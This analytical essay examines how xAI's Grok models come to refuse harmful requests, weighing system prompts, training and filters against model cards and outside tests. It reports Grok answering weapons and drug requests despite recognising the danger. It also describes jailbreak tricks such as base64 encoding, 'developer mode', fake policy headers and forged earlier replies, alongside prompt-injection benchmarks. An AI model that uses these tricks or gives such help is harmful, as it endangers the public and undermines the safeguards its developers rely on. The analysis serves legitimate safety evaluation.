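The purpose of Grok's system prompt has almost reversed since 2025. For Grok 4, it specified what the model should refuse, while for Grok 4.5 its main stated aims are honesty and fewer needless refusals. xAI also says that system prompts "give special attention" to the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, so they still cause some refusals. If they served only the two main aims, removing them might make Grok refuse more.

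xAI is less specific about how it trained Grok 4.5 than it was about Grok 4.20. It names human feedback, automatic checks and grading by models, but not reasoning about the policy or practice against attacks. It may have kept the earlier method without repeating the description, or it may have replaced it. Grok 4.3, an intermediate version, appears in the card only in comparisons of ability, so those results don't help to trace how refusals changed.

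SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes the same layers in nearly the same words, but gives more detail on the sources of the model's behavior. Grok 4.5 generated example conversations for the fine-tuning, and the company used automated checks to remove problematic ones. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, lists Grok 4.6 as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5". Grok 4.6 may therefore have started with Grok 4.5's tendency to refuse some requests, and learned to refuse more by training on its replies. But the conversations covered science, software and office work, so they may have contained few refusals.

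Grok 4.7 has a new base model, so it could not inherit refusals from an older model's weights in this way. xAI would have had to teach it the policy from scratch or train it on examples from an older Grok. According to Deutscher's headline, Grok 4.7 launched with "safety upgrades". Better results on safety tests could come from that training or from stronger filters.

xAI's frameworks show a similar move towards training for hacking requests. In the December 2025 version, which xAI (2025) wrote to comply with a California law on AI transparency, the company still relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent cyberattacks. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) says that it also trains its models to refuse requests for offensive hacking and to withstand jailbreaks, with filters and monitoring as further protection. It had reason to do more by then, since it also says that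 frontier models can give attackers "meaningful uplift".

### Would Grok refuse without refusal training?

In its December framework, xAI says its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data", which it attributes to "incidental alignment resulting from post-training". If this is true, it matters less how much refusal training xAI did. The company had used the same words in August 2025 and kept them in June 2026.

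A model could learn to refuse requests in several ways that its developer didn't intend. The internet now contains many conversations in which an AI assistant refuses a dangerous request, and a model that learns to act as an assistant may copy those refusals. People who rate replies for general quality may mark down one that helps with a murder, even if nobody has asked them to consider safety. A developer may also fine-tune a model on replies from another model that was trained to refuse. In that case, the claim would be true only in a narrow sense, because the safety training was done on the other model.

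The claim also depends on how often a model must refuse before "tends to" applies. A model that declines 60 of 100 malicious requests tends to refuse them but still helps with 40. A rate like that would make the claim consistent with xAI's admission about earlier Groks and serious crime in the Grok 4 card from the same day in August.

Accidental refusals would probably serve xAI's purposes poorly. They would reflect how other chatbots behave or what raters like, so the model might refuse a crude joke but answer a polite request for malware. Without training on disguised requests, it might also be easy to jailbreak. xAI says it is developing ways to train its models to "robustly resist" such requests, so it does not claim that natural refusals are enough.

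The remark only partly helps xAI. It is some evidence that a bare Grok would refuse some requests, contrary to the most extreme version of the critics' claim. But a company that believes its models refuse naturally has a reason to do less refusal training. If xAI did so, the training would be weak, as the critics say, but xAI's wish for a permissive assistant would not be the cause.

The claim is still in the June 2026 framework, but that adds little evidence for it. The passage still describes xAI as "developing training methods", nearly three months after the company explained the methods it used on Grok 4.20. xAI probably carried the text over without testing the claim on its newer models. A proper test would be to train a copy of Grok without any safety examples and measure how often it answers with an empty system prompt and no filter.

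### What xAI leaves out

None of the model cards includes an answer rate from before safety training. xAI says safety training was able to "greatly improve" resistance to attack in both Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, which suggests that it has made some comparison, but it publishes only the final rates. Guan and colleagues published such a comparison for an OpenAI model, using versions that had safety data in fine-tuning, in reinforcement learning, in both or in neither.

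xAI also never says how much refusal data it used, or how it divided the data between subjects, languages and types of attack. Its public summary of training content gives only a band for all the text behind Grok 4.5, more than 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). That says nothing useful about refusals. Suppose xAI had used 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each. They would come to 2.5 million tokens, or one part in four million of the smallest total in that band, and a programme a hundred times larger would still be far too small to notice. The number of examples would not settle the matter by itself, since a few thousand varied ones can teach more than a million near-copies, but it would help to distinguish a serious effort from a token one.

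xAI also does not make clear what it means by a model without safeguards, though it removes them to measure Grok's capabilities. For Grok 4.20, xAI reports abilities "before safeguards are implemented", and for Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an "unrestricted configuration" to test the model's hacking skills. The company does not explain how it produced either version.

If xAI removed only the prompt and the filters, then Grok 4.6 with its ordinary weights reproduced known software flaws in 79.7% of the tasks on CyberGym, a test that includes building working exploits. That would not necessarily break xAI's policy, because the tasks may look like legitimate security research. If the company instead used a version from before refusal training, it could show how much that training achieves by running its standard set of harmful requests on that version and publishing the answer rate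 next to the final model's.

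## What the safety prompt says and how it works

xAI has never published its training data, but it has published some of its prompts. It began posting them on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" on X unprompted, according to the news article *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. At the time, xAI and Anthropic were among the very few large AI companies that made their prompts public. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes a since-deleted post in which Igor Babuschkin of xAI gave the reason, which was that users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok.

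The public record of Grok's prompts has gaps. In July 2025, xAI blamed an instruction for Grok's antisemitic posts, but Willison could not find it in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he urged it to automate the process. A few days later, Willison (2025) reported that xAI did post the new wording on GitHub after changing another prompt. But in September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page still listed the last update as 18 November 2025, one day after Grok 4.1 came out. Unless the company has kept the same prompts since then, which seems unlikely, the repository doesn't show the prompts used with the 2026 models.

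The GitHub user pre63 posted what appears to be the full safety prompt for Grok 4 on a page titled *Safety Instructions*, last edited in December 2025. This copy is not xAI's own file, but it is consistent with what the company has said. It lists the same twelve forbidden activities as two of xAI's model cards, in the same order, and includes the honesty instruction and jailbreak warning that xAI mentions in the Grok 4 card. Details that appear only in the copy are less certain.

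### What the prompt forbids and allows

Grok should decline a request that shows clear intent to engage in one of these activities:

| Area | Activities on xAI's list | Details only in pre63's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Making or sharing sexual abuse material; sexual exploitation; enticing or soliciting children | Includes fictional abuse material |
| Violence and weapons | Violent crime or terrorism; making, modifying or distributing weapons or explosives; chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Ordinary weapons and explosives count only if they are illegal everywhere in the US |
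| Computers | Unlawful hacking; cyberattacks such as ransomware | None |
| Deception | Social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access | Includes phishing and forged government documents |
| Drugs | Making or distributing Schedule I drugs, the most tightly controlled class in US law | Exempts drugs approved for therapeutic use |
| Critical infrastructure | Physical damage; hacking or disruption | Gives hospitals, transport and power grids as examples |

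The list is narrow in places. Read literally, it doesn't cover a gun that is legal in even one state. It also omits self-harm, because the policy is about harm to others. xAI leaves self-harm to its input filters.

The copy includes an option between refusing and answering in full. If someone asks a general question about a forbidden activity, such as how to hack a website, Grok should give a high-level answer without details the person could act on. It should do the same for jokes and impossible requests, such as how to destroy the universe. So Grok should refuse to write the email that tricks a neighbour out of her password, but should explain in general terms how such emails work.

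This partly makes up for the weakness of a rule about intent, because a poisoner who hides the plan gets an overview but no recipe. But Grok has to decide what counts as an actionable detail, and the copy contains little guidance on that. Grok also has to respond to hypothetical stories, including ones about chemical warfare, and the text doesn't specify how much chemistry a story may contain.

Much of the prompt is meant to stop Grok from refusing requests. xAI tells it to assume good intent, treat users as adults and not lecture them when they ask something edgy. It also tells Grok not to take the words "teenage" or "girl" as proof that someone is underage, or assume that an AI-generated invoice is fraudulent. xAI allows dark or violent themes in fictional sexual content involving adults. The broadest instruction is "Do not enforce additional content policies", which tells the model to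 drop any other refusal habits it has learned.

The safety prompt makes Grok more restrictive in some areas and more permissive in others. Without it, Grok might help with more cyberattacks but also refuse to write more dark fiction. A test that included only forbidden requests would detect the extra help with cyberattacks but not the extra refusals of fiction.

### When instructions conflict

In the copy, the safety instructions have the highest priority and only their first version is valid. A heading marks where they end, and Grok should ignore any later attempt to change them. The heading is useful because a business customer's instructions also go into the system prompt, directly after xAI's. Without it, a customer could add a paragraph headed "updated safety policy", and Grok would have little evidence that xAI hadn't written it.

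xAI also warns Grok about particular tricks. Users may hide a request in a code such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. They may invent an "uncensored" character for Grok to play or announce that it is now in developer mode. Law enforcement, the copy adds, will never ask Grok to break the rules.

Grok should not trust even its own earlier replies, because the user may have edited them. This can happen through the API, where a customer's software often sends the whole conversation with each new request. The customer can insert a reply in which Grok seems to have begun explaining how to build a bomb, hoping that the model will continue.

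All of this works only if the model has learned an instruction hierarchy, as xAI tried to teach Grok Code Fast 1.

### From the policy to a refusal

Suppose a user asks Grok 4 to write the email to the neighbour. With the policy in place, the process should go roughly like this:

1. xAI's software puts the safety instructions first, then the rest of the system prompt, then the user's message, and passes it all to the model.
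2. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its thinking before it replies. With the policy in view, it can compare the request with the list, and it finds that phishing is a form of social engineering.
3. It checks whether the intent is clear and whether any of the permissive clauses apply. The user has named a real target and wants her password, so this is not a story, a joke or a general question.
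4. It concludes that it should decline. That conclusion is now part of the text from which the model predicts its next words, which makes a refusal much more likely.
5. It writes a short refusal.

xAI reports that this reasoning makes Grok 4's refusals more precise as well as greatly reducing its harmful answers, so that it declines only when someone clearly intends harm. These two aims usually pull against each other, but a written rule with exceptions could plausibly serve both, because the model can check the exceptions before it decides. xAI gives no over-refusal rate for Grok 4, however, so readers have to take the claim about precision on trust.

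xAI makes the same claims for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, in nearly the same words. That is weaker support than three separate findings would be, because xAI reused text from card to card, apparently without checking it against the new results. For all three models, it says that it observed robustness to prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. In its test of this, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 but 26.9% of the time against Grok Code Fast 1, which is hardly robust.

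### The fixed prefix

For Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, xAI turned the safety prompt into a fixed prefix, a block of text that it places before every conversation. Business customers can write their own system message, but xAI appends it to the prefix, so they can add to the safety policy but can't replace it. In pre63's copy, the safety instructions also come first, followed by the ordinary description of Grok.

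xAI credits the prefix with two effects on Grok Code Fast 1. The first is that the model less often invented policies while reasoning. A model that has learned from examples of refusals, without seeing the rule behind them, may guess at the rule. Asked for a villain's threatening speech, it might decide that a policy against violent language applies, although no such policy exists, and refuse. With the real policy in view, it can check. Invented policies are thus one way that refusal training leads to over-refusal, and a prompt can correct it.

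The second effect, the saving in training, is the best support in the company's own documents for the critics' third premise. If R(*n*, prompt) is the share of forbidden requests that a model refuses after *n* training examples, the claim amounts to

R(*n*₁, prefix) ≈ R(*n*₂, no prefix), where *n*₁ is smaller than *n*₂.

To use invented figures, 2,000 training examples with the prefix might work as well as 5,000 without it. A developer that stops at 2,000 saves some work, and its model refuses just as reliably while the prefix is there. If the prefix is removed, the model has had 3,000 fewer examples than it needs to refuse that reliably.

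But the formula treats the prompt and the training as separate, even though xAI trained this model with the prefix in place. Without the prefix, the model might do worse than one trained on the same 2,000 examples with no prefix, because it came to depend on the prefix, or it might do better, because it learned the policy from thousands of repetitions. One could find out by training one copy of the model with the prefix and another without it, then testing each copy both ways. Of those four results, xAI has published only the one for a model trained and tested with the prefix.

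xAI also doesn't say how much training the prefix saved. Its claim would be true whether the prefix cut the training by a tenth or by nine-tenths, and a cut of a tenth would hardly support the idea that much of the safety work is left to the prompt.

### One added line about honesty

xAI has published a proper before-and-after comparison for honesty. The test was MASK, which measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and the model was Grok 4 Fast, which can answer with or without reasoning first. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "Answer factual questions truthfully and do not mislead the user". If someone asked it to present incorrect information, it was to remind them briefly of the truth.

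| Mode | Dishonesty rate without the line | With the line | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.47 | 0.21 | 55% |
| Without reasoning | 0.63 | 0.54 | 14% |

With reasoning, a few dozen words in the prompt removed more than half of the lies without any retraining. A prompt can therefore change a Grok model's behaviour a great deal. However, this result is about honesty, and the effect on refusals could be larger or smaller.

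Part of the improvement may also come from the reminder. A model could write the same misleading press release, add a note that the figure is wrong, and no longer be marked as lying. The user would already know the truth, and the people who later read the press release would never see the note. xAI does not say how many of the improved answers did this.

The gap between the two modes suggests how the line works. A model that reasons first can identify that a task would involve misleading someone, apply the instruction and change its approach before it starts the reply. Without that step, the model has to follow the instruction from the first word, and the same instruction has much less effect. If safety prompts in general work this way, a developer that tests a prompt on the reasoning version can't assume that the faster, cheaper version is equally safe.

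Yet Grok 4 Fast's refusals show almost no such gap. xAI reports that, with the prefix in place, the model answered 0.00 of forbidden requests in both modes, and no more than 0.01 with a jailbreak added. (In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI later admitted that its earlier tests had covered only the English requests.) One explanation is that xAI had trained Grok 4 Fast to refuse but relied on instructions for honesty, so the model needed reasoning to be honest but not to refuse. If so, the refusals came in good part from training, which counts against the critics. But the prompt may also have been enough, because the forbidden requests were blatant and it may take little reasoning to match a request for ransomware with a ban on ransomware. Tests using requests with less obvious intent would help to tell these explanations apart.

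xAI did not include the honesty instruction in the prompt it deployed with Grok 4 Fast. Instead, it recommended that developers who care about truthfulness add such instructions and turn reasoning on. Honesty instructions also don't work equally well everywhere. Grok 4 had one in its prompt and still lied about twice as often as Grok 4 Fast did with the added instruction and reasoning on, though the models and perhaps the wording were different.

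### The prompt's role in 2026

By July 2026, in the Grok 4.5 card, xAI was describing the system prompt mainly as a way to encourage honesty and prevent needless refusals. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI describes training the model to refuse and then says that prompts "further steer" it, which makes the prompt sound like an addition to that training.

The change is probably smaller than those descriptions suggest. If pre63's copy is accurate, the 2025 prompt already included instructions to be truthful and to answer hypothetical questions. The difference is that xAI no longer mentions the list of things to refuse, though its prompts still give special attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Those harms have the most potential victims, so it makes sense to keep a written reminder about them even if training now handles the rest.

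xAI may also have kept the whole list. The promise to "train and instruct" its models to refuse is in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) and again in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect two weeks before the date of the Grok 4.5 card. "Instruct" most naturally means a prompt. The newer version also extends the rule to clear intent to engage in "dual-use activity", a term for work that can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Taken literally, that would cover a good deal of ordinary biology and security research, which is the kind of refusal that xAI says its prompts are meant to avoid.

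Whether the list is still there makes a large difference to the critics' argument. If it is, the prompt may be preventing many harmful answers, as it did for Grok 4. If only the passage on weapons remains, the prompt would mostly push Grok towards answering requests about hacking, fraud or drugs.

The published results can't settle this. On HackerBench, Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless tasks and complied with 6.9% of the harmful or dual-use ones, but it was tested with all of its usual safeguards.

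Reading the prompt would answer the question, but even an up-to-date repository might not have contained it. xAI promised to publish the prompts for its consumer products, but Grok 4.6 launched first through the API, coding tools and Microsoft Office add-ins, with the consumer apps to follow.

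## Tests with and without the prompt

Comparing a model's answer rates with and without its safety prompt can mislead, because a model already trained to refuse gives fewer answers that the prompt could prevent. To separate the prompt's effect from training's, a tester would need answer rates for four versions of the same model: one with neither refusal training nor a safety prompt, one with only the prompt, one with only the training, and one with both.

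Suppose, with invented figures, that the answer rates looked like this:

| | No safety prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **No refusal training** | 80% | 5% |
| **Refusal training** | 20% | 1% |

In the untrained model, the prompt cuts the answer rate from 80% to 5%, or by 75 points. If the developer trains the model first and adds the prompt last, the prompt cuts the rate from 20% to 1%, or by only 19 points. It is the same prompt in both cases, and neither figure is more correct than the other. A reasonable compromise is to average them, and to do the same for training:

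prompt: (75 + 19) ÷ 2 = 47 points

training: (60 + 4) ÷ 2 = 32 points

The averages add up to 79 points, the whole fall from 80% to 1%. Game theorists call this kind of average a Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among the people who produced it.

Measured as a ratio, though, the prompt is about equally effective in both models. It divides the answer rate by 16 in the untrained model and by 20 in the trained one. The 20 is probably the most useful number for someone deciding whether to delete the prompt, because the trained model would answer twenty times as many dangerous requests without it.

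A model card that reports only the version with both safeguards gives readers just the 1% figure. A very different model could also end up at 1%. It might answer 80% of the requests with neither safeguard, 60% with only the prompt and 2% with only the training. Training would then account for 68.5 points of the 79-point drop and the prompt for 10.5. The critics would be right only about the first model, but both models' cards would show the same result.

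Only xAI can fill in the top row, because doing so requires a copy of Grok that never had refusal training. Outsiders can sometimes fill in the bottom row through the API, but not if xAI puts a fixed prefix before every conversation, as it did with Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast.

xAI evidently has some of the missing figures. In the Grok 4 card, xAI says that the policy in the prompt made the model refuse "far more harmful requests" and also made it less willing to carry out harmful tasks with tools, which it could know only by testing both ways. It published a pair of figures for Grok 4 Fast's honesty, but none for refusals.

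### xAI's published scores

Most of xAI's refusal scores belong in the bottom right-hand cell:

| Model | Prompt during the tests | Harmful requests answered | With a jailbreak | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (API) | Includes refusal policy | 0% | 0–1% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fixed safety prefix | 0% | 0% | 17% | 26.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | Fixed safety prefix | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
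| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | Fixed safety prefix | 0% | 0–1% | 10% | 3% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | Normal product prompt | 7% | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | Normal product prompt | 5% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | Not stated | 0% | 0–1% | 30% | 33% |
| Grok 4.5 | Normal safeguards | 1.1% | 0.73% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | Normal safeguards | 0.93% | 0.04% | Not reported | Not reported |

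Lower is better in every column. A range means the result depended on whether xAI put the attack in the user's message or in the system prompt.

The harmful requests come from xAI's own collection, and until Grok 4.5 each was a single message that plainly broke xAI's policy. AgentHarm, which xAI ran without jailbreaks, gives a model tools and asks it to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud or harassment. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent that is working on a legitimate task, for instance to make it send out private data. AgentDojo scores are poor evidence about refusal training, because a refusal policy may not help much against such attacks. Sending an email is legal, and the instruction to do so need not show any bad intent.

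xAI admitted in the Grok 4.1 card that the 0% scores for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast were for English only. It tested Grok 4.1 in all six languages of its test requests, and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

So the rise from 0% to 7% doesn't show that Grok 4.1 was less safe than Grok 4. If Grok 4.1 with reasoning also refused everything in English, and each language had an equal share of the requests, it would have answered about 8.4% of the requests in the other five languages. That would suggest its safeguards worked less well outside English, but xAI gives no breakdown by language.

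Oddly, Grok 4.1 answered more harmful requests without a jailbreak than with one. This may be because xAI looked for jailbreaks that made the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused, so its count may leave out requests the model already answered. Or an obvious attack may reveal bad intent, which Grok is supposed to look for under the policy.

The fall from Grok 4.1's 5–7% to Grok 4.20's 0% is easier to interpret. For both models, xAI describes the same collection of requests in the same six languages, so the improvement is probably real. It also fits the more elaborate refusal training that xAI describes for Grok 4.20. But xAI's automated audit, which puts Grok 4.20 under more pressure, found violations in 14% of chat scenarios.

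Grok 4.20 also did much worse on the agent tests. It may have learned to refuse mainly in chat and been less able to apply that training to long tasks with tools. Or xAI may have run the tests without the refusal policy in the prompt. Adding that policy had lowered Grok 4's AgentHarm score, so leaving it out could have raised Grok 4.20's. In that case, training would have been enough to make the model refuse blatantly harmful requests in chat, but agents would still need the prompt.

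xAI then dropped both agent tests. It also made the harmful requests harder, by including some with well-hidden intent, so Grok 4.5's 1.1% may represent better safeguards than Grok 4.20's 0%. The difference between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 is too small to mean much. In a set of 5,000 requests (an invented size), it would come to eight or nine answers, which chance could easily produce.

SpaceXAI reports that between those two models, the answer rate on its main set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but the rate on StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden requests, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Grok 4.6 answered 1.0% of the time in long conversations designed to wear down its refusals.

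xAI has shown that it can test one safeguard separately. In the Grok 4.1 card, it reports that the input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and 0% of restricted chemistry requests. When the requests included an attack on the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. A reader can thus see what the filter does without help from the model, and xAI could publish the same kind of result for the prompt.

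### Grok 4 in July 2025

The most direct outside evidence about Grok 4 without a prompt comes from SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025). SplxAI sells security products for AI systems, including a tool that strengthens system prompts. Five days after Grok 4 came out, it published results from more than 1,000 attack scenarios. It tested Grok 4 with no system prompt, with a basic prompt for a finance chatbot, and with a version of that prompt that its tool had strengthened. It also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with no prompt. Higher scores are better here:

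| Model and prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, no prompt | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, no prompt | 33.78% | 18.04% | 0% |
| Grok 4, basic prompt | 90.74% | 98.81% | 86.18% |
| Grok 4, strengthened prompt | 93.60% | 100% | 98.20% |

Security includes protecting restricted data and resisting hostile instructions, while business alignment means staying within the job the company has set. Without a prompt, both models scored zero on business alignment, which is unsurprising because they had no description of the job.

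If the safety scores are treated as pass rates, Grok 4's failure rate fell from 99.6% to 1.2% when SplxAI added the basic prompt. The drop was about 98 percentage points, compared with 19 in the invented example. Without supporting instructions, whatever refusal training Grok 4 had did almost nothing against these attacks. This is strong evidence for the critics' claims about weak training and reliance on prompts, at least for Grok 4 in July 2025.

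The test has limits, though. SplxAI used attacks, and a model that gives in to an attack may still refuse the same request when asked plainly. GPT-4o also failed on safety about 82% of the time, so the attacks were hard to resist even for a model with more effective training.

SplxAI also never tested GPT-4o with a prompt. With one, GPT-4o might have reached 98% as well. The results therefore show that Grok 4 scored lower without a prompt, but not that other models can do without one. Derek Johnson notes in CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* that many language models need some security prompting, although Grok 4 lagged behind some of its biggest competitors.

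The basic prompt was also very different from xAI's. A finance chatbot can refuse a question about explosives because it has nothing to do with finance. Refusing correctly is harder under xAI's safety prompt, since Grok is supposed to answer general questions about explosives and refuse only some questions on the subject. SplxAI gives no over-refusal rate, so it is unclear how many harmless requests Grok 4 refused with the basic prompt.

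SplxAI has a commercial reason to make an unprotected model look dangerous and its own tool look effective. The tool also rewrites a prompt after each failure and retests it until the model resists the original attacks, so the best scores partly reflect tuning to those attacks. But the tool added only 1.2 points on safety and 2.9 on security. The basic prompt, which any customer could have written, produced nearly all of the improvement. Dorian Granoša, SplxAI's lead red-team researcher, said that Grok could act responsibly but "just needs strict marching orders".

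On 10 and 11 July, an independent tester sent Grok 4 direct requests, with no elaborate jailbreak, about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, illegal drugs, extremist propaganda and suicide. Grok gave detailed answers in every category. The summaries of its reasoning sometimes described a request as dangerous or illegal, but Grok still answered. This suggests that the model could recognise these harms but had no firm tendency to refuse to help with them.

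The tester published examples but did not count how often Grok answered or compare it with a rival model. Some of the requests did not state a harmful purpose, so xAI's rule about clear intent might not have covered them. The tester also seems to have used the consumer product, which has its own system prompt. By 15 July, xAI appeared to have added simple filters for chemical, biological and self-harm requests, but the tester found that the original approaches still worked.

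xAI's score of 0% for Grok 4 appeared in August, about five weeks later. Part of the contrast must come from differences between the tests, since xAI used only requests that showed clear intent. But if Grok 4 really did improve a great deal in that time, a new prompt and better filters are the likeliest reasons, because a company can change them much faster than it can retrain and retest a model. In the card, xAI describes the system prompt as something it had added "on top of our safety training".

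### Microsoft's tests

Microsoft sells access to Grok and many other models through its cloud service, Azure, and evaluates those it sells directly. Its catalogue entry *Grok 4* (2025) reports that the model was "less aligned" than the others. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests.

In *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* (2026), Microsoft reached the same conclusion about a later model, so it added a safety prompt that customers cannot turn off. It evidently thought xAI's own safeguards were not enough for business customers. Microsoft does not say how much difference the prompt made.

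The assessments of newer models were no better. Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3* describe the models as less safe than the others Microsoft sells directly, with significantly higher jailbreak success rates. For Grok 4, Microsoft had said that customers "should" use safety instructions and its separate content filter. For the newer models, it requires both and warns that these measures will probably not remove all the risks.

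Microsoft makes money selling Grok, so it has little reason to exaggerate the model's faults, although it sells competing models too. Its findings also cover several versions, so a rushed launch is unlikely to have been the only cause of Grok 4's problems. The findings are a useful check on xAI's score of 0% for Grok 4.20, because Microsoft tested the same model and formed a very different view of it.

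But Microsoft counts as harmful some material that xAI allows. Its list for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 includes sexual content, violent content, hate and the glorification of self-harm. A model with few forbidden requests would do badly on such a test even if it refused all of them. The jailbreak results are better evidence of weak refusals, but Microsoft does not say whether xAI's own safety prompt was active when it ran the tests.

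### Grok 4.1 Fast against four rivals

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, compared Grok 4.1 Fast with leading models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance. They used five sets of text questions and had Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, judge most of the replies. They then applied 30 kinds of jailbreak to another 100 harmful requests. The table gives the share of replies that counted as safe, so higher is better:

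| Model | Average of five question sets | SORRY-Bench | StrongREJECT | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 92.3% | 96.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 88.0% | 93.3% | 41.2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 90.5% | 75.0% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 92.3% | 96.7% | 33.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 60.7% | 58.3% | 46.4% |

Grok gave unsafe replies to about 173 of the 440 potentially unsafe instructions in SORRY-Bench. The average in the table includes BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that has little to do with refusals. Without BBQ, Grok averages 65.8% and the others average between 84.9% and 90.0%, so the bias test does not explain the gap.

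These results are much worse than the 5–7% answer rate that xAI gives for the ordinary Grok 4.1, but Grok 4.1 Fast is a separate model and was tested differently. The classifier's definition of unsafe probably covers some replies that xAI's policy permits. For three of the question sets, Ma and colleagues also removed the easy questions and sampled 100 from the rest, so a safe rate of 79% on such a sample does not mean that Grok mishandles 21% of typical dangerous requests.

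Under attack, Grok came second of the five models. It withstood every attack on 4 of the 100 requests, while GPT-5.2 did so on 6 and two models on none. Ma and colleagues write in their summary that Grok ranks "last or near-last across all dimensions", but their own results contradict this. If Grok refuses requests that show signs of bad intent, an attack may supply a sign that the plain request lacks. This may explain both Grok's relatively good result here and why xAI's Grok 4.1 answered fewer requests when they came with a jailbreak.

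Ma and colleagues also tested the models in 18 languages. Grok scored lowest, at 45.97%, and GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 77.50%. The paper gives the same figure for Grok's compliance with regulations, so one of the two may be a misprint. If the language score is right, it supports the suspicion that Grok's safeguards were weaker outside English.

Ma and colleagues conclude that Grok shows "minimal internalization of safety concepts" and relies heavily on superficial filters. This is close to the critics' argument, but the scores cannot establish it. Each model gets one score per test, and a low score shows only that all the active safeguards together were weak.

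Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from the same month, has a similar limit. It examined Grok in its mobile app, on its website and on X, and rated its overall risk "Unacceptable". The organisation, which reviews media and technology for families, criticised Grok's age checks and content moderation as well as its safety failures. The rating is useful to a parent choosing an app, but it also covers image generation and companions, and it reveals little about the text model's weights.

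### The newest models and over-refusal

The published results for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 are much better, and some come from outside xAI. In Scale AI's test of radiological and nuclear requests, both models refused correctly 97.9% of the time. LatchBio reportedly found that Grok 4.6 was the best at refusing dangerous biology requests. xAI says it ran its own weapons tests of Grok 4.5 with all safeguards on.

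Grok 4.6 also complied with far fewer requests than its rivals on HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own cybersecurity test. It complied with 6.9% of the harmful or dual-use requests. With their developers' usual safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 22.8%, GPT-5.5 with 25.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. But SpaceXAI decided which requests a model should refuse, and a rival might deliberately allow some of the dual-use ones. Grok's lower rate therefore shows that it follows SpaceXAI's rules more closely than its rivals, which did not have to follow them.

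The same test provides the clearest over-refusal scores for Grok. Grok, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of the harmless tasks, while GPT-5.5 refused 1.1%. In a separate internal test of AI research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 2 of 29 and GPT-5.5 refused 1, and SpaceXAI notes no refusals by Grok. These results suggest that Grok rarely over-refuses in technical work. They don't cover fiction, politics or medical questions, where a rule about intent is harder to apply.

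xAI has more data on over-refusal than it publishes. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI says that it used harmless requests paired with harmful ones to guard against over-refusal, but it gives no score for them. Its biology and chemistry tests also include harmless questions, yet for Grok 4.6 SpaceXAI reports only that the model refused 100% of the dangerous ones. A model that refused every question about biology would get the same score.

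One biology result may come from Grok without its prompt. BioUseBench, another internal test, includes highly sensitive questions that are not malicious but whose answers could help someone make a biological weapon. Grok 4.5 refused 83.3% of them and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7%. SpaceXAI says it ran the tests in that part of the card without production safeguards unless stated otherwise, and it states no exception for BioUseBench.

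If that is right, and if "production safeguards" includes the system prompt, then Grok 4.6 refused about nine in ten of these questions because of its weights alone. That would be the best evidence yet against the claim that Grok's training is weak, and the model would be far stricter in biology than a rule about clear intent requires. But it would be strange to measure refusals with the safeguards off, and SpaceXAI may have forgotten to mark the exception. In the same part of the card, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which it could not have done if it had refused most of the questions.

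## When a changed prompt changed Grok's behaviour

Several times in 2025, Grok's replies on X changed within hours of an edit to its prompt. No company retrains a large model that fast, so the weights probably stayed the same while the prompt changed. That makes these episodes a kind of natural experiment, but they are much messier than a proper test because nobody knows what share of Grok's replies went wrong, users mostly shared the worst ones, and xAI may have changed other things at the same time.

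### February 2025: sources about Musk and Trump

By 23 February 2025, people on X had found a new instruction in Grok 3's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction didn't always work. VentureBeat reported that the user who posted screenshots of it still got a foul-mouthed attack on both men from Grok.

xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. An employee had thought it would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation, he said, according to Fortune (2025). xAI removed the line once users pointed it out.

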